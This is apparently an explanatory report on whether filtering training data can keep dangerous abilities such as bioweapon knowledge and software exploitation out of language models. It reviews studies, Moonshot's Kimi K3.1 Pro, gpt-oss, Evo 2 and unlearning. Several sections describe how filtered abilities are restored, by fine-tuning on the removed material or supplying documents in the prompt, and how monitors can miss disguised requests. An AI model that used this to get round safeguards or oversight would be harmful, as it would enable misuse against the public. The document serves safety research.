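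In April, Google DeepMind combined the sections on AI research and misalignment in its safety framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version is an improvement overall, but it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework after the Astra results. The company had started monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, which required about 20% extra computation.

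Anthropic's policy describes how the argument for a model's safety has to change as models improve. When it first becomes plausible that a model could sabotage its developer's work, the argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations", because the model probably isn't good enough to succeed. As those limitations get harder to show, developers need other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on what the model can reach, and signs that it doesn't tend to deceive people. The same shift happens with weapons and hacking, where companies now depend on filters and refusals to stop people from using abilities the model has. Google DeepMind notes that these safeguards may fail once someone else obtains the weights.

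## Can a dangerous ability be kept out by filtering the training data?

Data filtering is meant to stop a model from learning something dangerous, whereas refusals and other filters act after the model has learned it. GPT-2 could still translate a little French even though OpenAI had removed the French pages it found from the training data, but nobody was trying to produce a model that knew no French. Since 2025, several teams have tested data filtering properly by training pairs of models that differ only in their data.

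### How a filtering experiment works

1. The researchers choose a forget domain, which is the subject the model should not know, and a retain domain, the neighbouring subjects it should still know. For example, they might try to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and keep the rest of biology.
2. They run a classifier over the training data. This is a program that estimates how likely each text is to belong to the forget domain.
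3. They remove every text that scores above some threshold, and usually add harmless text so that the total stays the same.
4. They train one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the original data.
5. They test both models on both domains.
6. They train the filtered model on texts from the forget domain and measure how much of this it needs to catch up. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model could do the same.

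A low threshold removes more dangerous texts but also discards harmless ones, such as a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs so they don't spread pathogens.

### The test most of these experiments use

Nobody can safely publish an exam in making biological weapons, so researchers use a substitute. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024, has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing gets 25%. One biology question asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary knowledge in gene therapy.

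*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that the creators of the WMDP benchmark removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. A model can therefore pass WMDP without knowing the dangerous details, though one that fails probably lacks them too. The questions test only factual knowledge.

A model can also get many WMDP questions right without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, while the researchers' own unfiltered model got about 50%. They therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other is a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation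 of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien's team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and from UK AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered the data in two stages. First, they used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on WMDP's biology topics. Over 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. The rest went to a classifier trained partly on papers labelled by experts. No version of the filter added more than 0.83% to the computation used in training.

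The "strong" filter was cruder because it skipped the classifier and discarded the 8.4% of pretraining documents that the keyword list had flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training but used the classifier for the last stage, when the team switched to higher-quality text.

| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
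| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models performed near randomly only on the cloze version of WMDP, though people often summarise the result as if it covered the whole benchmark. On multiple choice, they stayed about ten points above chance. With the options in view, a model may be able to rule some out using general biology or patterns in how people write tests. The filters did very little damage to other knowledge. Averaged over four general benchmarks, the strongly filtered model scored half a point lower than the unfiltered one, and the weakly filtered model scored nearly two points higher.

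The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 papers that had supplied the keywords. They continued for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, and report that the models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles also did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the comparison safeguards.

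Filtering failed when the team supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but about as well as the unfiltered model when given them, because filtering had not affected their ability to read. This matters a great deal for a chatbot with web search, which can look up anything publicly available. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

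O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, because WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which are deliberately fairly harmless.

### How 2.9 points became 33%

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, the same month O'Brien's team first released their work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered model got 30.8% of WMDP questions right, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. They described this as a 33% reduction, measured relative to the 25% expected from random guessing.

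The 33% comes from counting only the part of each score that is above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so it lost 33%.

This is a reasonable way to measure it, because a model with no knowledge at all would still score 25%. But a third of a small number is a smaller number. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Then its accuracy is

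k + (1 − k)/4

On this assumption, the unfiltered model had learned the answers to 11.6% of the questions and the filtered model 7.7%. The margin of error on each score was 0.4 points, so the drop of about four points is almost certainly real. But the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that the experiment couldn't have shown a large drop.

By the same calculation, O'Brien's strong filter removed 42% of the advantage over guessing on the stricter multiple-choice test, and the weak filter removed 50%. On the cloze test, the strong filter removed all of it.

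Chen and colleagues also compared six classifiers on artificial documents, made by having Claude answer harmful and harmless questions. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a small fine-tuned model to flag documents and tried Claude as a second check. Adding the second check left the trained model with slightly more dangerous knowledge than no filtering. The team suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, so a classifier's score on artificial documents may be a poor guide to how well it works as a filter. They did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge lost through filtering.

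### Removing words instead of documents

Alec Radford had seen one weakness of document filters while working on GPT-2. Much of the model's French came from short quotations in English pages, and a document filter could not have removed the quotations without also removing the English around them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. One article in their data, about growing vegetables in water, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove the part about disease and keep the rest, while a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article.

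Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain. Biology was the hardest part of the retain domain to protect because it is close to medicine. Their classifier read the text in both directions, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on what comes before and after it.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, the flagged tokens stay in the text, but the training algorithm doesn't reward the model for predicting them. In the second, a blank marker replaces each flagged token. The second method removed more medical knowledge, and both did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than a document filter that removed the same amount of medical knowledge.

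The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions when trained on filtered data, while their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed. The models with token filtering were about a tenth as likely to answer common health questions correctly as models trained on unfiltered data, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

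#### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The most striking number in the study is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine. To get it, Rathi and Radford:

- trained a filtered model using an amount of computation C, and measured its loss on medical text,
- used their series of unfiltered models to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss,
- divided C by that amount.

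For the largest model, the result was over 7,000 with token filtering and around 30 with document filtering.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the number of weights and the number of training tokens together, so computation grew with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model with 21 million. With document filtering, it would be about as good as an ordinary model with about 330 million.

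The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights. The figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending their curve to smaller models, so it is less reliable than the figure of 30.

An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much computation to get the filtered knowledge back. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text, the models caught up with the unfiltered ones after less than 0.2% of the tokens used in pretraining. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At the largest model size, undoing the best token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, but undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien's team had found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two teams compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently (one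 by loss, the other by test scores), so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

### What a filter misses

Real filters make mistakes. Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added more errors, filtering quickly became less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

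Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a much worse case, in which only half of the training data was labelled and the filter treated unlabelled documents as harmless. They trained models with 800 million weights and tried to withhold subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. On those subjects, the filtered models were as good as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The filter therefore had almost no effect, slowing the learning of these subjects by a factor of about 1.2.

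Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer a formula that helps explain why small leaks matter. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games but withheld most of the practice at responding to check. (A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with it immediately.) If the training keeps a fraction f of the examples, then

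odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The odds compare the probability the model gives to legal moves with the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. A model trained on every example has odds(1), and a model trained on none has odds(0).

Suppose full training gives odds of 100 to 1, and no examples at all gives 1.5 to 1. A filter that misses 3% of the examples then gives

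0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 1.5 = 4.5

The model now assigns about 82% of the probability to legal moves, rather than the 60% a perfect filter would leave, so the odds of a legal move are three times as high.

The numbers in this example are made up, but the formula closely predicted the chess models' results. It also worked for models with 7 billion weights that had lost most of their training on national capitals. For several other skills, the researchers had to adjust the formula to fit the results.

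### Do larger models make filtering easier or harder?

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Frontier model developers need to know how the results change with size, and four studies from 2026 address this. Rathi and Radford wrote one, Roland and colleagues another, and Marosi and Antal a third. The fourth is about proteins.

A protein language model works on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. In training, it learns to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained these models with and without viral proteins in the training data.

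| Study | Size of models (weights) | What the researchers withheld | Gap between filtered and unfiltered models | What it took to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | medicine | grew with size | under 0.2% of pretraining tokens, a share that fell with size |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language | grew with size | not measured, but a fixed 0.5 million tokens helped larger models less |
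| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | viral proteins | grew with size | under $80 of computing, a cost that rose with size |
| Marosi and Antal | up to 7 billion | chess replies, capitals, the programming language Rust and others | grew as models improved | usually a few per cent or less of the data needed from scratch, falling as models improved |

All four found that the gap widens, and Roland and colleagues suggest why. A small model is still learning how sentences work, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics has to come from texts about nuclear physics, which the filter removed.

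Filtered models can improve with size even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues compared their models' predictions about mutations in viruses with laboratory results. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation between the two rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. If a certain amount of knowledge is enough to make a model dangerous, a filtered model could eventually reach it, but later than an unfiltered one. Marosi and Antal therefore describe filtering as a delay.

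Retraining also gets more effective as models improve. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights on data containing only 3% of the usual amount of Rust. It correctly predicted 52% of the words specific to Rust, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they then trained it on the normal data, it closed half of this gap using 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

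The studies disagree about whether larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, probably in part because the researchers set up the training differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the same amount of retraining became a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data and found that the share rose with model size.

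These results suggest that the models in Deep Ignorance might have fully recovered the filtered ability if O'Brien's team had continued the attack. Marosi and Antal point out that the attack's 300 million tokens amounted to only 0.055% of the models' pretraining data, whereas they trained their own 7-billion-weight model on Rust for much longer. Maiwald and colleagues treat the attack's 10,000 steps as enough to undo the filter, and estimate the cost at about $50 of computing. But O'Brien's team reported only that the filter withstood that many steps, so $50 is better understood as the cost of an attack that failed. The cost of a successful attack is unknown, but nothing in the later studies suggests that computing power would be the obstacle.

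The remaining obstacle is getting the data. Most of the relevant sequences for protein models are public, but for weapons, an attacker may have to find or write the material. Someone who already has a complete set of instructions has less need of a model to explain them.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few that somebody puts in the prompt. None of the four studies included a model with more than 7 billion weights, so their results don't rule this out.

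### Could a model work out what was removed?

The most fundamental objection to filtering is that a model that reasons well enough could in principle work out the missing knowledge for itself, as the people who first discovered it did. A good theoretical physicist with no access to texts about bombs could still calculate roughly how much uranium is needed to sustain a chain reaction. The abilities a model would need for this, such as reading papers, calculating and planning experiments, are the same ones that make it useful to scientists, so a developer can't filter them out without giving up most of the model's value.

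*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides some evidence that models can infer a fact that appears in none of their training documents. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. A filter that looks at documents one at a time would miss clues like these, because each is harmless on its own. But the clues in these experiments were plentiful and the answers simple. The ability was unreliable when the hidden pattern was complex, especially in smaller models.

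Marosi and Antal's chess models are a more natural test. Some of them trained only on games without a check, so their training included no replies to check. At the first check in a game, these models' top-ranked legal reply still matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training.

In a related experiment, chess models that could read the replies to check but were never trained to predict them gave about half of their probability to illegal moves that ignored the check. They could judge which reply was good, but had not learned that they had to reply. When the researchers restored the missing training, the first million tokens, less than 1% of what a new model would need, shifted a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check. The quality of the replies didn't change, because the models had already learned to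 choose good moves from ordinary chess.

To check that the filtered models were not quick learners in general, Marosi and Antal also taught them a scrambled version of the rule, with the correct moves swapped for arbitrary ones. A new model learns the real and scrambled rules equally fast, but the filtered models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, because they had already learned much of what the real rule required.

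Reinventing a major idea is harder. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress a model's memory of a well-known algorithm, then had the model try to reinvent it. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms, and the ones they recovered tended to be simple. Unlearning leaves traces of the original knowledge, so models that had never seen the algorithms might have done worse. But the study dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so these failures are weak evidence about what the best models could reinvent now.

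### Facts and skills

Much of this evidence makes sense if we separate specific facts from general skills. Filtering can withhold a fact that appears in few documents and can't be inferred from anything else. Many facts in biology are like this. Somebody had to do an experiment to find out what a particular mutation does, and a model can't work out the result by reasoning alone. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families of viruses from the data mostly hurt the models' performance on those families, and that training on the others could not make up for the loss.

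General skills are much harder to withhold, because many harmless texts teach them. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance could still read an abstract and answer questions about it, and the chess models could still tell a good move from a bad one. Filtering also seems less effective at changing a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably help a model resist attempts to make it behave badly, perhaps because being rude or compliant doesn't require rare knowledge.

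Most real tasks need both facts and skills, but in different proportions. Someone making a biological weapon needs many specific facts, some of which are rarely written down. A hacker can get most of the necessary facts from the program under attack, and otherwise needs mainly programming skill. So filtering should work better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, removing texts about hacking would have made only a limited difference.

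That prediction has not had a good test. Roland and colleagues withheld papers on cybersecurity, but they measured how well their models predicted such papers, not whether the models could break into computer systems. The results with Rust are perhaps closer to a good test. Marosi and Antal's model, trained on 3% of the usual amount of Rust, wrote code that compiled (meaning a computer could turn it into a working program) in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Some of that success must come from the Rust that remained, and some probably comes from other programming languages.

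Even a model that can reconstruct the missing knowledge may be safer than one that remembers it. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would need a lot of reasoning to fill the gaps, and most models write out much of their reasoning. A company that runs the model on its own computers could monitor that reasoning and stop it before the model reached an answer. If a user runs an open-weight model on a computer they control, nobody else would be monitoring its reasoning.

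## Has filtering worked in models that were released?

In October 2026 Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its successor to Kimi K3. Hacking should be among the hardest abilities to withhold this way, because it depends heavily on ordinary programming. Moonshot also trained a similar version without the filter and published the scores of both versions, which developers of commercial models rarely do.

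### Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers usually train on more carefully chosen text. Moonshot removed the security tasks and material but kept the general programming tasks.

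Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual defences switched on.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores of Kimi K3 and of an open-weight model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The last column of the table estimates each model's chance of success on a single attempt, p, by solving

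score = 1 − (1 − p)³

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Estimated chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% | 54% |

Filtering doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released model still solves four tasks in five. An attacker could also make up the difference by trying again. At 43% per attempt, four attempts would solve 89% of tasks and five would solve 94%. (This assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. In practice, extra attempts would help less with the hardest tasks.)

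The comparison is also evidence about where hacking skill comes from. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, while Beren Millidge suspected direct training on attacks. Retraining a copy of Mythos Preview without security tasks could settle the dispute, and Moonshot did something close to this with its own model. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the filtered version scored 47.7 points higher. About 83% of the improvement therefore remained without the security data, or a little over 70% by the estimated chance per attempt.

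This favours Anthropic's explanation, though the model came from a different company. It isn't conclusive, because the filter may have missed a lot of security material. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is only partly right, because the original mix of tasks included security tasks.

#### What the model had already learned

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Moonshot began removing data only after K3 had been pretrained, so anything K3 had learned about software flaws was already in the weights. Leaving security material out of the later stages stops the model from learning more, but doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining.

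Moonshot's result therefore can't show the effect of filtering from the start of pretraining, which the Deep Ignorance experiments tested. To find out, the company would have had to repeat K3's pretraining, which would have cost far more. Filtering from the start might have had a larger effect. But the model would still have learned to program, and judging by Moonshot's own numbers, most of its hacking skill seems to come with programming ability.

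#### What outsiders could check

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. Even at one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a hobbyist couldn't retrain it on a home computer, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the necessary machines.

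The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before the weights came out. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model scored 64% on the firm's Cyber Index, up from 41% for Kimi K3. On another security test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, the score rose from 58% to 95%. These results show that K3.1 Pro is much better than its predecessor at security work, but they don't show how much the filter removed, because the firm had no unfiltered version to compare.

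The Cyber Index also measures something different from Moonshot's exploit test. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed it around defence, so it scores how well models find and fix vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro beat a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on this index, 64% to 57%, but lost to DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test. We would expect this result if the filter had reduced attacking skill more than defensive skill, but the evidence is weak because the two tests had different tasks and different testers.

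A better check would be to give K3.1 Pro the 41 exploit tasks that UK AISI and CAISI used in July. Kimi K3 completed none of them, yet it solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, where models get a hint. So 81% on Moonshot's test could correspond to a much lower score on harder targets. Anyone with the hardware can now measure this, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the filter's 9.5-point effect.

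#### Was 9.5 points enough?

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, was to avoid open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that had been available for at least three months. The company adds that open models are useful to people who maintain old software, which rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capability should spread gradually.

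On Moonshot's own test, the filter's effect was just large enough to matter by this standard. K3.1 Pro came second to DeepSeek's open-weight model, but would have beaten it without the filter.

A relative standard permits more capable models each time a competitor releases a stronger one. If every open-weight developer followed Moonshot's principle, open models would still keep getting better at hacking, a few months behind the best proprietary ones. That delay could be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, but it would not help people whose software nobody maintains.

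### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

Filtering should work better for biology, because someone making a biological weapon needs many specific facts. Anthropic reportedly removed some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It wanted to keep the model below the level at which its policy required stronger safeguards. After testing, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so it released the model with those safeguards.

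In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that the idea is attractive, since nobody can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. But he said Anthropic had run into several problems:

- Removing only very specific information, such as texts directly about these weapons, had a fairly small effect on what the models could do.
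- Removing more had mixed results. Going far enough would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and with it much of the models' value to scientists.
- Models increasingly look things up for themselves. Anthropic tried filtering for this too, but didn't think it gave enough protection.

Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Wei said these were also easier to update when someone found a new way around them. He did not rule out that filtering might work for subjects with few beneficial uses, such as research on how developers keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

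Wei's first point fits the modest drop that Chen and colleagues had measured at Anthropic.

#### O'Brien's questions

Kyle O'Brien, who led the Deep Ignorance study, welcomed Wei's account but didn't think it should change many minds without more detail. He wanted to know:

- how much dangerous knowledge the filters removed, and how much neighbouring knowledge, compared with an unfiltered model,
- whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned words or a more careful filter with several stages,
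- whether it replaced the removed texts with harmless ones on related subjects, or later trained the model on extra safe material,
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or had the model carry out realistic tasks designed by experts,
- whether Anthropic ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The question about replacement texts matters most for Wei's argument about the harm to science. O'Brien's team found that replacing the flagged documents with more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic only deleted texts, it may have overestimated that harm. But O'Brien's models were small and were tested on multiple-choice questions. Helping a working biologist takes much more knowledge than passing such a test, and harmless and harmful knowledge overlap most in the most advanced biology.

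Anthropic could answer most of these questions fairly cheaply. Pretraining a model like O'Brien's takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, which costs some tens of thousands of dollars on rented chips. However, results at this size might not hold for much larger models.

O'Brien also suggested that a developer could avoid part of the trade-off by pretraining one model on filtered data and then making two versions. More than 99% of users would get the ordinary version, which might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version on the removed texts and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. This would rely on the fact that a filtered model relearns a subject easily, which is usually a weakness of filtering. The approach wouldn't work for open weights, since anyone who obtained the expert version could pass it on.

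#### Does a model with web search need a filter?

The growing use of web search suggests a more basic objection to filtering. Even if a filter kept a model from learning anything about chemical weapons, the model could still search the web and reason about what it found. The developer would therefore need some way to prevent this, such as monitoring. But monitoring that reliably did so would also stop a model that had learned the answer in training, so the filter would add nothing.

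This argument is strong if the monitoring is nearly perfect, but real monitoring sometimes fails, and then filtering can still help. A model that has memorized a dangerous fact can reveal it in one answer that the monitor misses. A filtered model has to search for the fact, read the results and then answer, which gives the monitor more chances to detect the problem. How much this helps depends on how often the monitor would miss every step. A user who has found a reliable way to disguise requests might get past it every time.

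### What OpenAI filtered from gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the accompanying document, in which OpenAI says it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o.

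OpenAI gave no figure there for how much text the filters removed or how much difference they made. To test how dangerous others could make gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a copy before the release to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing. This copy still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold for biology.

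That test was more demanding than checking whether the model refuses, and it was useful for deciding whether to release gpt-oss. But it provided little evidence about whether the filters worked, because gpt-oss might have fallen short of o3 even without them. Finding out would require running the same attack on an unfiltered copy.

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked on Deep Ignorance, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter properly, but are so secretive that outsiders can't tell whether they do. Goldman adds that the companies worry about competitors and copyright claims. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because researchers can ask gpt-oss questions about biology but can't tell from a wrong answer whether OpenAI removed the relevant text or the model never learned it.

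### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025. It learned to predict the next letter in genomes from across the living world, about nine trillion letters in all. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences.

As a safety measure, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria. Deciding what to remove was much easier than it is for a language model, because genome databases record which organism each sequence came from, so nobody needs a classifier.

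The exclusion worked as Evo 2's developers intended, at least at first. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses and the effects of mutations in them. But researchers have since fine-tuned it on viral genomes and recovered some of the missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in their protein models.

### How cleanly do the subjects separate?

| Model | What the developer wanted to withhold | What it wanted to keep | How easily a filter can tell them apart | Reported effect |
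|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants | other genomes | easily, using database labels | poor at these viruses until others fine-tuned it |
| gpt-oss | hazardous biological knowledge | biology and medicine | with difficulty in advanced work | no separate figure |
| Claude models | knowledge of chemical and biological weapons | biology and chemistry | with difficulty in advanced work | small for narrow filters, mixed for broader ones |
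| Kimi K3.1 Pro | exploiting software flaws | programming and fixing flaws | poorly, since the skills overlap | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

Filtering removed an ability most clearly in Evo 2, where the subjects were easiest to separate, and did much less to remove hacking ability. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that ease of separation explains the results. For instance, Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training.

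How long the effect of filtering lasts depends more on how hard the missing data is to get than on how cleanly it can be separated. Evo 2's developers used labels to find every unwanted genome, but anyone else can use the same labels, and most of those genomes are public. Practical knowledge about making weapons is harder to separate from the rest of biology than those genomes were from other genomes, but some of it is hard to find, so an attacker may struggle to train it back into the model. Material about software flaws has neither advantage, because it is mixed in with ordinary programming and much of it is public.

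### O'Brien's change of mind about open weights

In autumn 2026, after Moonshot's announcement, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can train a model on the missing material or include that material in the prompt. His study had reported some of these limits, but he now thought it had been too optimistic because it concentrated on what filtering could do.

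His reason was that AI could now do the work itself, which made it valuable even to someone who had to supply the information. In the summer of 2025, he had argued that an attacker who could already find the relevant papers would gain little from giving them to a chatbot, since the attacker could just read them. A year later, AI agents were running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to write code.

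This weakens a common defence of filtering, that anyone who has the missing documents no longer needs the model. The defence works fairly well if the person wants instructions, but badly if they want a model to read hundreds of papers, write the software and analyse the results. Someone making a weapon would still need a laboratory and materials, but a hacker could leave nearly the whole job to the model.

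O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought Moonshot's results looked weak, and that headlines about curbed hacking skills hid this. One reader asked which companies he meant, since open-weight developers had published very little about filtering. The objection is fair, and Moonshot itself claimed only to have kept its model behind the frontier. But the public can get the impression that filtering is robust even if companies don't believe it.

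He still thinks open models are worth having, partly because outside safety researchers depend on them. He wants their developers to invest heavily in safeguards that survive retraining and that stop a model from reasoning about a forbidden subject even when someone supplies documents about it. He expects this to be very hard, and thinks it needs new science more than larger versions of existing methods.

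## Can an ability be confined or removed inside a model?

O'Brien wanted safeguards that survive retraining, and filtering partly provides them. But a developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and every user then gets the same model. Some teams instead try to remove an ability from a finished model. Others train the model so that the ability ends up in a known part of the network, which the developer can then delete. This would restore the control Synapse's engineers had in 2007, when their system went on answering questions in French without its Portuguese module.

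### Hidden or gone?

Training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place. Unlearning is supposed to remove the ability, but a model that has stopped giving an answer may still have that answer in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols:

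I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the true date, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is its weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another.

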